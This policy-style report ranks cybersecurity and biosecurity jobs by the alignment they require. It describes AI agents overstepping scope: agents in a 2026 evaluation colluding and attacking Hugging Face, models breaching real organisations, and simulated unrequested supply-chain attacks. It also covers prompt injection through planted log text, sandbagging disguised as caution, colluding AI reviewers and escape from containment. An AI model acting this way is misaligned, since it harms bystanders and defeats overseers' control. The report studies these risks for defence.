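In 2025, researchers at RSAC Labs and George Mason University showed in experiments that an outsider without an account could plant misleading text in a system's logs and lead AI agents that manage computer systems into harmful "repairs". Qian found a similar weakness in models that read threat reports. Neither result measures how likely a real intruder would be to succeed against a well-protected responder, but both suggest that an owner shouldn't rely on the model to recognise a trick.

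Filtering out hidden instructions solves only part of the problem. An intruder can also leave false clues that contain no instructions, such as signs of ransomware on the central server. Even a perfectly loyal AI might then shut the server down, causing the outage the intruder wanted.

The Five Eyes guidance gives a hypothetical example of a hostile request from inside a company. An AI that installs updates has permission to write to files throughout the company. An employee asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The AI does both, although the employee had no right to delete the logs himself. Security specialists call such an AI a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its permissions by someone who has fewer.

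The owner can limit the damage by dividing the work. One AI reads the logs and may only fill in a short form, choosing an action from a fixed list and naming a machine. An ordinary program checks the form against rules that the AI can't change, such as a list of servers it may never touch and a maximum number of actions per hour. A hijacker can still make the AI choose the wrong laptop, but can't make it delete the logs, because that action isn't on the list. The owner should also store the logs where the AI can't alter them, as the Five Eyes agencies recommend.

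None of this stops an AI with wrong aims from doing too little. It could isolate the laptop a few minutes late, after the intruder has moved on, and the delay would look like caution. The intruder may also be an AI. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, often by reusing exposed passwords. If the intruder and the responder are copies of the same model with the same wrong aims, the responder may protect the intruder, so the network's owner should keep some detection that doesn't depend on that model.

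### Tests of autonomous responders

Much of the public research on autonomous response uses simulated networks. In the CAGE Challenges, competitions run by defence researchers from the Five Eyes countries, software agents protect a small simulated network from a scripted attacker. The agents can inspect machines, remove malicious programs, set up decoys or restore a machine to a clean state. In the second contest, an agent lost points when the attacker gained control of a machine, and also when the agent restored one, because restoring a machine interrupts its users.

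The agents learned to defend the network they had practised on. But Wolk and colleagues, whose team came second, reported in *Beyond CAGE* (2022) that their agents did worse on unfamiliar networks. The agents also did worse against a new attacker, even though it was less efficient than the ones they had trained against. On a real network, the agents would always face intruders they had not trained against.

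These agents were not language models and read no text, so an intruder could not mislead them by planting instructions in a log. Language models are better at making sense of an unfamiliar network, but an intruder can mislead them this way. Good results from one kind of agent are therefore weak evidence about the other.

The Australian guide recommends testing an AI in the owner's network, with noisy data, missing information and simulated attacks. But the Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. Owners should also practise working without the AI, in case they have to switch it off during an attack.

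### Job profiles

Narrow actions, such as isolating a laptop or suspending an ordinary account, require moderate alignment if people have approved each type of action in advance, fixed rules limit how many the AI can take, and someone else can reverse them without the AI's help. Resistance to hijacking matters most, because the limits already contain much of the harm the AI could do if it had the wrong aims.

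An AI needs to be very well aligned to be trusted to shut down central servers, restore from backups or block traffic for many organisations on its own. Human approval lowers this requirement, but less than it seems to if the approver sees only the AI's account of the evidence. The approver then has a few minutes to decide and must rely on that account, much as a minister relies on a threat assessment.

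| Factor | Narrow, reversible actions | Wide or irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before use | Poor for the individual decision. Fixed rules can reject actions outside the agreed limits. | Very poor if the AI acts alone. Moderate if a person examines the original evidence before approving. |
| Size and reversibility of harm | Small for each action, and people can usually undo it in minutes. Larger if many happen at once. | Very large. Services may stop for days, and nobody can recover overwritten data without a copy. |
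| Access | Moderate. The AI reads logs and can use a short list of controls. | Very large. It needs administrator rights over central systems. |
| Time for review | Seconds to minutes, so review mostly comes afterwards. | Minutes to hours. Staff on night duty can often approve in time, and restoring can usually wait. |
| Hostile input | Very high. Intruders write part of what the AI reads. | Very high, with a stronger motive, because a hijacker could cause the outage himself. |
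| Hazardous by-products | Some. The AI learns which alerts lead to action and which do not. | Serious. It learns which systems the organisation cannot work without. |

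## Acting against attackers on systems one does not own

Containing an intrusion on one's own network leaves the attacker free to try again. Some defenders therefore want to disable the attacker's servers or clean the machines the attacker has taken over. An AI doing this would act on computers whose owners have not given permission, often without knowing what else people use them for.

### Four kinds of active defence

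Active cyber defence means interfering with an attacker's operation as well as keeping the attacker out. Lawfare, a website on law and security, says the term typically refers to action on someone else's network, but people also use it for traps on their own. It takes four main forms:

- setting decoys on one's own network
- seizing an attacker's servers or domain names (the names that lead to websites) under a court order
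- removing malware from victims' machines
- disrupting the attacker's systems, for example by deleting data or shutting down a server.

Seizure usually doesn't involve breaking into anything, because a court can order the company that hosts the server or registers the domain name to hand over control. The last two forms do require access to other people's computers.

| Kind | What the defender has to know | Who else it may harm | Legal authority | Risk of escalation |
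|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys | Nothing about who the attacker is | Almost nobody | Generally clear | Very low |
| Court-ordered seizure | Which servers or names the attacker uses | Others who use the same server or name | A court order, which may have no force abroad | Low to moderate |
| Removal from victims' machines | Which machines have the malware, and what removal will do to them | The victims | A warrant at home, contested abroad | Moderate if a foreign state planted the malware |
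| Disruptive attacks | Who controls the target and what depends on it | Owners of hijacked machines and anyone who relies on them | Contested | High |

People can seldom check a judgement about who carried out an attack, and even a defender who identifies the attacker correctly can strike a computer that belongs to someone else. Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) points out that criminals routinely work through hijacked servers without their owners' knowledge.

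Suppose an AI identifies 20 servers as belonging to criminals and has a 95 per cent chance of being right about each. If its errors are independent, the chance that it is right about all 20 is only about 36 per cent, so an operation against the whole list would probably harm at least one innocent owner.

### From Welchia to PlugX

In August 2003, while a worm called Blaster was spreading through a flaw in Windows, an unknown author released another worm, Welchia, which entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Welchia searched for new machines so aggressively that it overloaded networks. It disrupted Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy's internal network, and the State Department's system for checking visa applicants failed for several hours. The author may have meant well but had no way to stop the worm after releasing it. Nobody supervised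 it, so there is no reliable count of the machines it repaired or harmed.

The FBI took a much narrower approach in 2021, after hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. The hackers had left web shells, small programs that let them return to a server. Owners removed them from thousands of computers, but hundreds remained, according to Hunton's *Court Authorizes FBI to Remove Web Shells from Compromised Microsoft Exchange Servers* (2021). On 13 April, with a court's permission, the FBI copied the remaining web shells it could reach and sent each server a command designed to delete only the web shell.

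The FBI removed the web shells without the owners' knowledge or consent, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes web shells from infected Exchange servers*. The Justice Department warned that owners might still have to patch their servers and remove the hackers. The FBI helped less by leaving that work to the owners, but it also risked breaking less.

The operation against PlugX, which ended in January 2025, was similar. According to the FBI, China had paid a hacking group to develop a version of this malware, which can control a computer and steal from it. French police and the security company Sekoia.io led the international work after finding that they could command infected machines to delete the malware. Help Net Security's *FBI removed PlugX malware from U.S. computers* (2025) reports that the FBI first tested the commands and found that they did not disturb the computers' normal functions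 or collect their contents.

The FBI used nine warrants to delete PlugX from about 4,258 US computers and networks. TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers* explains that the FBI didn't tell owners beforehand because the hackers might have changed the malware. The Justice Department said owners would receive notice through their internet providers.

The FBI's finding of no side effects came from its own tests. If a similar command damaged one machine in 1,000, an operation of this size would damage about four, and the operator might not know whether one of them belonged to a hospital.

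Neither FBI operation needed an AI to make decisions on the victims' machines, because people had chosen a narrow command in advance. An AI could help write such a command and test it on copies of infected systems, while people decided whether to send it. This would require only moderate alignment, because people can check a short, fixed command far more thoroughly than they can predict what an AI agent will do inside an unfamiliar machine.

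### The Citadel takedown

A court order does not guarantee that an operation will spare bystanders. Criminals used the Citadel malware to steal banking passwords and to control groups of infected computers called botnets. In June 2013, Microsoft said it had disrupted more than 1,400 Citadel botnets. It had taken control of about 4,000 domain names with a US court's permission.

The Swiss security project abuse.ch said that nearly 1,000 of those names already belonged to security researchers, who were using them to find infected computers and warn the owners. If that is right, people working against Citadel held about a quarter of the names. The court had heard only from Microsoft before it issued the order, so nobody was there to point this out.

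Microsoft also sent infected computers new settings that let them reach antivirus websites again. This probably helped most owners, but abuse.ch objected that Microsoft had altered computers around the world without their owners' consent. A lawyer writing for Mondaq (2026) cites the criticism of the Citadel operation as a warning to companies that now want to be more aggressive.

An AI might have checked the 4,000 names against lists of researchers' servers and prevented much of this harm. But an AI that drew up the list of names itself could repeat the mistake on a larger scale, and a judge would be unlikely to notice.

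### What American law allows

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime in the United States to access a computer without authorisation, and lets people who suffer losses sue. It has no exception for victims who want to strike back. Companies may still set decoys, monitor their own networks, pass information to the government and ask courts to seize malicious servers, according to Mondaq.

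The Act does exempt lawfully authorised work by law enforcement agencies. A memorandum that President Trump signed on 12 August 2026 appears to rely on this exemption. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) sets up a programme in which vetted American companies may spy on foreign criminal groups' systems, and disrupt or destroy them, on the government's behalf. The main safeguards are:

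- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, review each operation, and the company needs written approval before it acts.
- The directors may not approve operations likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force under international law.
- A company that discovers it has exceeded the approved limits, for instance by reaching an American's computer, has to stop and notify the government immediately.
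- The government may require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

An operation may not target a group that is part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction. But officials must assume a group is independent unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so weak evidence about a group's backers favours allowing an operation.

The public text has no rules specifically for AI agents, though it tells officials to use automation where appropriate. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *License to Hack* that AI agents would make operations more likely to exceed their approved limits. The company's duty to stop begins only when it discovers the problem, and a fast agent could do a great deal of damage before then.

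The programme's operating procedures were due by 11 October. Four days later, officials were still preparing to appoint its leaders and had not settled how to pay or protect companies, according to *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Threat Disruption Center, which the government opened in November, carries out an earlier order from March. Companies in the center act under their own terms of service, for example by pausing a victim's payment or banning a scammer's account (Help Net Security, *US enlists private firms to cut scammers off from victims’ cash*, 2026).

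Companies that join the August programme could still face lawsuits. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) says it is unclear how far the exemption for law enforcement covers a private company acting for the government. It adds that an American contract gives no immunity in the country where the target's server is located. An AI cannot bear this liability, so the company and the officials who approve an operation need to be able to reconstruct what the AI did and why.

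### Japan's law of 2025

Japan has kept this work inside the government. A law passed in May 2025 lets the police enter and disable servers that attackers are using, including servers abroad. The Self-Defense Forces may do so in especially serious cases. An independent commission must normally approve each operation, but officials may inform it afterwards if there was no time to ask.

That exception for urgent cases is reasonable for human officers, who would need it only occasionally. With an AI that can act within seconds, every case could look too urgent to wait for approval. If Japan uses AI for this work, it will need to define urgency by the harm that waiting would cause, not by how fast the AI can act.

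### Arguments for and against striking back

Supporters first cite the scale of the crime. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, and most victims never file a report. Private companies also run much of the infrastructure and have skills that governments would find expensive to copy. Baldoni argues in *Fighting AI with AI* (2026) that governments can use those skills while keeping authority and accountability in public hands.

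Supporters also hope to deter attackers. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that operations against Russian criminals could force the Russian government either to let the criminals take the damage or to admit its ties to them. But he warned of much greater consequences if a company accidentally struck Russian intelligence personnel.

Other critics doubt that private companies would show restraint. Josephine Wolff of Tufts University, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation*, expects the volunteers to include "much crazier firms with many fewer lawyers" than Google or Microsoft. Her objection is strongest against companies that act on their own, and the August programme partly answers it by vetting companies and approving each operation. Chris Painter, a former State Department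 cyber coordinator, told Defense One that the programme might work with very strong oversight, but that a lot could go wrong.

In the same Harvard discussion, the computer scientist James Mickens imagined an automated firewall that detects an intrusion, traces it to London or Berlin and retaliates. He expects that if many companies had one, the result would resemble high-frequency trading, with algorithms reacting to each other in real time.

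A single mistake could start such an exchange. Suppose company A's AI wrongly traces an attack to company B and disables one of B's servers. B's AI then sees a real attack, correctly traces it to A and strikes back. A's AI takes this as proof that it was right about B. After the first error, each AI has good evidence for what it does, so better attribution would not stop them. This could happen even if each AI were perfectly loyal to its owner.

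Written approval for every operation would break this cycle if officials examined the evidence themselves. It would also remove much of the speed that makes automated retaliation attractive, but defenders can take most of the urgent steps, such as blocking a connection or freezing a payment, on systems they control. Baldoni recommends that companies act quickly on their own systems, within limits agreed in advance, and that governments decide whether to enter anyone else's.

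An AI that exceeded its limits could also cause a diplomatic crisis, because the country it attacked might not believe the attack was an accident. Baldoni notes that investigators would have to work out whether someone ordered the attack, the AI chose it, or an outsider had hijacked the AI. That could take weeks, and the country might retaliate before they finished.

### Agents that left their scope in 2026

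Several incidents in 2026 suggest that capable agents do not reliably stay within their scope. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In a brief independent investigation published in August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

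Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (August 2026), OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack had been over for a week by then, so a rule requiring OpenAI to stop once it discovered the problem would not have prevented any of the damage.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Harmful software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

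The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured similar behaviour in simulations that harmed no real organisation. It gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task with a defined set of targets and switched off the classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous cyber work. In 29.2 per cent of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its scope, through software those targets relied on. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

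### From evaluations to authorised operations

None of these results shows how often an AI would exceed its scope in an authorised operation. AISI's figures come from one kind of simulation, and an agent may behave differently if it suspects that its targets aren't real. A government or its contractor would also give an agent more careful instructions than it gets in a misconfigured test, and would probably watch it more closely.

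The missing classifiers make the AISI test less like ordinary use of Astra, but perhaps more like this job. Classifiers that block attacks would also block much of the work of disabling a criminal's server, so an authorised operator would probably need to switch some of them off.

The difference between Astra and Sol is also hard to interpret. AISI counted completed attacks, so a model could have a low figure because it stayed within its scope or because it tried to leave and failed. Sol's lower figure may partly reflect weaker skills. If so, a model could become more dangerous in this job as its skills improve, even if it is no more willing to break the rules.

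Anthropic's breaches may involve more honest error than wrong aims, since a badly configured test can leave a model unsure whether a system is real or a practice target. But similar confusion is common in real operations, which weakens this excuse. A criminal's server may look just like a small business's hijacked server, and an AI that carries on when unsure will do the same harm whatever its aims.

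The Hugging Face incident is the most worrying for this job. Hundreds of agents attacked an outside organisation while pursuing their objective. An operator who judges an AI by how many criminal servers it disables gives it a similar reason to go through a bystander's system if that is the easiest way to reach the target. The incident also shows that isolation can fail at a leading developer, so a contractor should not assume its own will hold.

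These incidents are a good reason not to let today's agents act alone on other people's systems. A run of clean evaluations would be weaker evidence for allowing it, because it could not cover every unfamiliar network an agent might enter.

### Job profile

This job depends most on restraint within scope. An AI with this trait keeps to the systems and actions that people have approved, even when going further would help it succeed, and stops when it can't tell whether something is in scope. An AI that wants to stop criminals but lacks this trait may damage a bystander's server to reach them, as the Welchia worm damaged networks while removing the Blaster worm.

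The AI's own restraint matters so much because the operator has few other ways to enforce the scope. On its own network, the operator can put an ordinary program between the AI and every machine. Outside that network, it can limit which addresses the AI contacts, but an approved address may lead to a server that many customers share. If the AI can run its own programs on that server, the operator's limits may no longer apply to those programs.

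The profile assumes that a court or government approves each operation and that a person can stop the AI at any time. Under these conditions, an AI needs to be moderately aligned to send a fixed command that people have tested. An AI that chooses its own steps on a victim's machine needs to be highly aligned, and one that disrupts an attacker's systems needs to be even more aligned. Without approval for each operation, no current evidence would justify delegating either job.

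| Factor | Removing malware from victims' machines | Disrupting attackers' systems |
|---|---|---|
| Checking before use | Good for a fixed command tested on copies. Poor if the AI chooses its own steps. | Poor. People can check the plan, but not everything that depends on the target. |
| Size and reversibility of harm | Large if a command damages thousands of machines. The operator can't repair them remotely if they stop working. | Possibly catastrophic if a state retaliates. Nobody can undo an attack on the wrong country. |
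| Access | Large. The AI can change computers whose owners have not agreed. | Very large. It needs the means to break into and damage systems. |
| Time for review | Usually weeks or months. | Usually days or longer, since defenders can take most urgent steps on their own systems. |
| Hostile input | High. The attacker has controlled the machines the AI enters. | Very high. The attacker may control everything the AI reads there. |
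| Hazardous by-products | Some. A removal command may show others how to control the infected machines. | Severe. The target may capture the tools and use them against others. |

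## Whether the jobs can be put in a single order

An AI that writes code with a machine-checked proof needs little alignment, and one that disrupts attackers' systems needs a great deal, so those two jobs are easy to put in order. Many other pairs are harder to order because one job has better checks while the other can do less harm. A complete order therefore depends on how much weight is given to the quality of the checks and how much to the potential harm.

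### Sixteen jobs on six factors

The table splits the six jobs into sixteen according to what the AI is allowed to do, since an AI that only flags DNA orders needs far less alignment than one that clears them. Each job has a score from 1 to 4 on each factor, and a higher score means the job demands more alignment. The scores are rough judgements based on the wording of the job profiles, and they assume the same safeguards. For access, 1 means small and 4 means very large. For review time, 1 means weeks or more and 4 means seconds or minutes.

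| Job | Checking | Harm | Access | Review time | Hostile input | By-products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code with a proof | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patching and rewriting code | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Finding new flaws | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Improving DNA screening software | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Flagging DNA orders | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clearing DNA orders alone | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
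| Proposing vaccine molecules | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Running an automated laboratory | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Choosing what enters trials | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Summarising threat reports | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Forecasting threats | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Judging intent or responsibility | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Narrow, reversible actions in an intrusion | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
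| Wide or irreversible actions in an intrusion | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Removing malware with a fixed command | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Disrupting attackers' systems | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

### Dominance

One job requires no more alignment than another if it scores no higher on any of the six factors. Decision theorists call this dominance. People who disagree about how much each factor matters can still agree on the result. Writing code that is proved correct scores lower than disrupting attackers' systems on all six factors, so it comes earlier in the order however the factors are weighted.

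Proved code also comes before 11 other jobs in the table. The exceptions are flagging DNA orders, summarising threat reports and taking narrow actions in an intrusion. All three have weaker checks, but a fault in an operating-system kernel could do more harm than needlessly flagging an order or isolating a laptop.

Vaccine design and DNA screening show why the jobs need splitting. Proposing vaccine molecules comes before clearing DNA orders because it scores lower on every factor except by-products, where the two are equal. But dominance can't determine whether it comes before flagging orders, because each job scores lower on some factors. A bad vaccine can do more harm than a bad flag, and vaccine work teaches the AI more that could help an attacker, but a flagging AI sees confidential orders, and people have less time to check what it does.

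Dominance orders 57 of the 120 possible pairs of jobs. It leaves some pairs unordered that most people could easily rank. For example, it doesn't put isolating a laptop before shutting down a central server, because isolating the laptop leaves less time for review. Two unordered jobs are therefore not necessarily equally demanding.

Dominance can also mislead if the six factors omit something important. They omit the volume of output and how much context a job needs. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which need little outside information are easier to divide up and give to less trusted parties. A programmer can hand over one function to be verified, but an analyst of foreign threats may need to see almost everything.

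### What weights would decide

Adding up the scores would rank every pair of jobs or show that they tie. With equal weights, proposing vaccine molecules and flagging DNA orders both score 11. If harm counts double, the vaccine job rises to 14 and flagging to 12, so flagging comes first. If checking counts double instead, the vaccine job scores 12 and flagging 13, so the vaccine job comes first.

Adding the scores makes sense only if each extra point multiplies the risk by about the same amount, because the expected-loss formula multiplies the share of faults that the check misses by the size of the harm. If each point on either factor meant a tenfold increase, it would cut the permitted rate of harmful outputs to a tenth, and the two factors would deserve equal weight. But going from 3 to 4 on harm can mean going from a long outage to a pandemic, which is much more than a tenfold increase,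 so harm should count for more near the top of the scale.

Hazardous by-products are harder to weigh. A perfectly aligned AI that looks for software flaws produces the same dangerous list as a misaligned one, so a job that scores high on by-products mainly needs secrecy and better protection against theft. It could be reasonable to give by-products a low weight when comparing only the alignment that jobs require, but not when deciding which job to start with.

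### Systems that are fit for the harder job only

Any single order also treats alignment as one quantity, although the jobs depend on different traits. Threat analysis depends most on honesty, intrusion response on resistance to hijacking, and active defence on the restraint to stay within scope. Searching for software flaws depends on the AI reporting everything it finds. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* similarly models the accuracy of an agent's beliefs and the closeness of its values to the principal's as separate variables.

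Suppose an AI is honest, well calibrated and hard to hijack, but tends to go beyond its scope when that would help it finish a task. A ministry might use it to judge who was behind an attack, alongside an independent team working on the same question, because the AI would have no tools it could use to overstep. The same AI could be unfit to patch software, because it might leave its test machine and try the patch on live servers to make sure it works. Yet patching scores no higher than judging responsibility on any factor in the table.

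Comparing two jobs by dominance assumes that the AI is equally likely to cause harm in both. This AI is more likely to cause harm in one, because its one bad trait matters there and hardly at all in the other. The owner could change the patching job by disconnecting the test machine from the network, but would first have to know about the trait.

Success in one job also establishes little about another. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that developers may be able to align a system for a narrow purpose under restricted conditions, but argues that this gives no general guarantee. It also cites work suggesting that no general procedure could certify alignment across open-ended conditions. This is a reason to prefer narrow jobs, and equally a reason not to assume that a system with a good record in one of them can be trusted with the rest.

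### The case for starting with the least demanding jobs

Despite these complications, there is a simple argument for beginning at the easy end:

1. Checks let people get useful work from an AI whose alignment they doubt.
2. That work makes the world less dangerous.
3. The added protection is enough, or it buys time and evidence for the next step.
4. People can afford to wait before delegating the harder jobs.

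All four have to be true for the argument to work, and serious people dispute each of them.

### A capable system behind a check

A proof checker examines the code an AI submits, but not what else the AI does on the machine it runs on. An AI that can write a verified kernel may also be able to break out of that machine, and it has the same dangerous abilities in every job, even a harmless one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, takes this view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI with broad abilities like a person's. He argues that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because both take the same skill. He thinks an AI much smarter than people could probably escape human control if people only looked at its outputs. He also expects sufficiently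 intelligent AIs set to check each other to reach an agreement at humanity's expense, which would make a second AI useless as a reviewer.

Carlsmith suggests there may be a "sweet spot", a range of capability in which AIs can greatly improve human defences but, given the precautions people take, cannot disempower humanity. The upper limit of this range depends on those precautions, so better security would widen the range, and AIs could help provide that security.

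He is not confident that people will benefit from this range. AIs might become able to take over before they become useful enough, or developers might pass through the range in a few months. People might also fail to get the AIs to do the work well. In his essay on automating research, Carlsmith gives one reason for hope. He expects any AI capable of causing a loss of control to be capable of alignment research at the level of top human experts, so such research ability would probably be available for at least some time beforehand. We can't infer from this how long that time would be.

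The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some support to both men's views. OpenAI's containment failed, but the attack came nowhere near disempowering humanity, and systems of similar ability still do useful work.

Developers can also restrict access to a capability even when an alignment assessment is favourable. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* describes a launch in which Anthropic reported low levels of misaligned behaviour but still warned that the model's cyber skills could do serious damage without safeguards. Neither the company nor the government treated the favourable assessment as sufficient.

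The first premise therefore holds only for a limited range of AI capability, and only if the owner both contains the AI and checks its output. If the AI can break out of its machine, the access score of 1 for proved code is wrong.

### Defences with one gap

Defensive work lowers the danger only if attackers can't go around it. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) proposes defending many areas at once, including computer security, biosecurity and physical infrastructure, so that one layer can stop what another misses. But it warns that this fails if a hostile AI can take over by winning in a single area. Its example is an AI that escapes, persuades someone to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, and then threatens humanity.

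Suppose, for illustration, that a hostile AI tries five independent routes to a catastrophe, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that at least one works is about 41 per cent. If defensive work cuts three of the routes to 1 per cent each, the overall chance falls to about 21 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the other two routes, so further work on the first three would hardly help.

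Halving the danger would still help a great deal, so the objection doesn't refute the second premise, but it does mean the easiest jobs may stop being the most useful. If hardened software leaves biology as the weakest area, the next month of AI work may do more good in DNA screening, even though some of that work requires more alignment.

Attackers also adapt to defences. One of Yudkowsky's examples in *AGI Ruin* of how an AI could kill everyone begins with emailing DNA sequences to companies that will make them. Universal screening of DNA orders might block that route. Yudkowsky would expect a sufficiently capable AI to find another, and he may be right, but closing the easiest route could be enough to stop a criminal with a less capable model.

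### Jobs too weak to prevent disaster

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the third premise. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that a safe system is of little use if another developer builds a dangerous one six months later. He therefore thinks somebody must use an early AGI to perform a "pivotal act", an action powerful enough to prevent that. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. He offers this as a mild overestimate of the power required, not as a recommendation.

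*“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* quotes the strict definition from Arbital, a website on AI alignment: "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Work that merely adds to a large pool of good things does not qualify. Arbital's example is an AI that can only say whether theorems are provable, which is close to the least demanding job in the table. Such an AI would advance mathematics, which can help alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many.

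In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that if people can foresee all the effects of an AI's plan before carrying it out, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that field. A plan that could save the world would rely on facts people don't know, so they could not check it. He concludes that there is no "pivotal weak act", one that would save the world but needs only an AI weak enough to be safe.

Machine-checked proofs are a partial exception because they cover only what is in the specification. A proof can establish that a kernel keeps two programs apart, but not that better kernels would make the world safe from a rival's AGI. Yudkowsky could accept every argument for proved code and still consider it too weak a defence against that threat.

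Yudkowsky does not object to limited jobs as such. Asked for a single "last question", he asked how to align a powerful AGI most quickly around a limited task that could save the world from unaligned AGI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives reasons why an AI may be easier to align for such tasks than for open-ended ones. The AI can ask its users questions, it needs only enough power for the task, and people only have to specify what it means to do that task safely. The page suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It also warns that an AI that carries out orders will be a temptation to its users for as long as they have it.

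So the disagreement is about how much the first jobs must achieve. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* replies that many institutions acting together could bring about a pivotal outcome without any one of them performing a pivotal act. They would have to solve very difficult coordination problems, but relations between AI companies and armed forces would be less dangerous than if one laboratory planned to act alone. Carlsmith also thinks that many small improvements could achieve as much as one drastic act.

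A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* compares AI with a nuclear power plant, where most safety comes from layers of protection rather than one heroic intervention. Others answer that many plans sound helpful but would not end the danger even if people carried out all of them. One adds that a six-year delay can be enough if there is a second plan that needs six years.

This last point is the most useful for the third premise. "Buying time" is an argument only if someone can say what the time is for. Carlsmith's answer for alignment research is to use AIs first on the research that is easiest to check, and to have them study how to evaluate the rest. This can go wrong even without sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues warn that people may combine correct results into an overconfident conclusion.

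The third of the four premises is the weakest. Better code, screening and vaccines would protect people from many criminals and from AIs like today's, but nobody knows whether they would protect people from an AI far more capable than the AIs that built them. The easy jobs are worth doing either way, but they are not a plan for surviving such an AI.

### The cost of waiting

The fourth premise depends on what attackers do in the meantime. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that defenders must develop offensive skill now. In the past, a sophisticated attack took so much expert labour that criminals saved it for valuable targets. AI agents remove that limit, even if most of their attempts fail. In a hypothetical case where each attempt costs $1 and one in a thousand succeeds, 10,000 attempts cost $10,000 and produce ten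 victims. If the attacker takes $5,000 from each victim, the profit is $40,000.

Zhuo and colleagues add that safety training and filters do little against attackers who run their own copy of a model, because these attackers can remove both protections. They argue that unreliability may not deter criminals from using AI agents, since early phishing kits were also unreliable and still made money. They conclude that defenders need agents that can attack test systems to help them predict what criminals will do.

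The proposal is narrower than its title suggests. The offensive agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, which are isolated copies of real systems, and developers would release stronger versions in stages. People would use the results to write patches and tests and to train separate agents that can only defend. Of the jobs in the table, this is closest to finding new flaws. The AI would learn how to attack but would not have permission to attack anyone, so the proposal doesn't support letting an AI disrupt criminals' servers.

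Both main safeguards are open to doubt. Isolation can fail, and an agent trained to attack would then be more dangerous than an ordinary one. Yudkowsky's point about red and blue cars applies to agents meant only to defend, since an agent that understands a flaw well enough to repair it may also understand it well enough to exploit it. Zhuo and colleagues themselves doubt that safety training alone can keep such skills from attackers, and suggest controlling who has access.

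otto.barten and Martin describe another disadvantage of waiting. A defensive AI has to obey the law, while a hostile one can steal money, break into servers and cross borders. Even a police AI may have to stop at the border. Defenders have some advantages, such as public trust and cooperation from the authorities, but these may not be enough.

Some jobs can wait longer than others. Disrupting attackers' systems can usually wait, but searching for software flaws and isolating laptops at night often can't.

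### Other ways to order the jobs

Principals could instead start with the most urgent job, or with the one that gives the most protection relative to its risk. The following invented figures for one large organisation show how these orders can differ.

| Job | Loss prevented in the first year | Expected loss from delegating | Loss prevented per unit of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code with a proof | 10 | 0.1 | 100 |
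| Isolating laptops in an intrusion | 300 | 2 | 150 |
| Disrupting attackers' servers | 400 | 50 | 8 |

Ranked by how much alignment they require, from least to most, the jobs are proved code, laptops and attackers' servers. Ranking them by urgency, measured here by how much harm a year's delay would do, reverses that order. If they are ranked by protection per unit of risk, laptops come first, then proved code, then attackers' servers.

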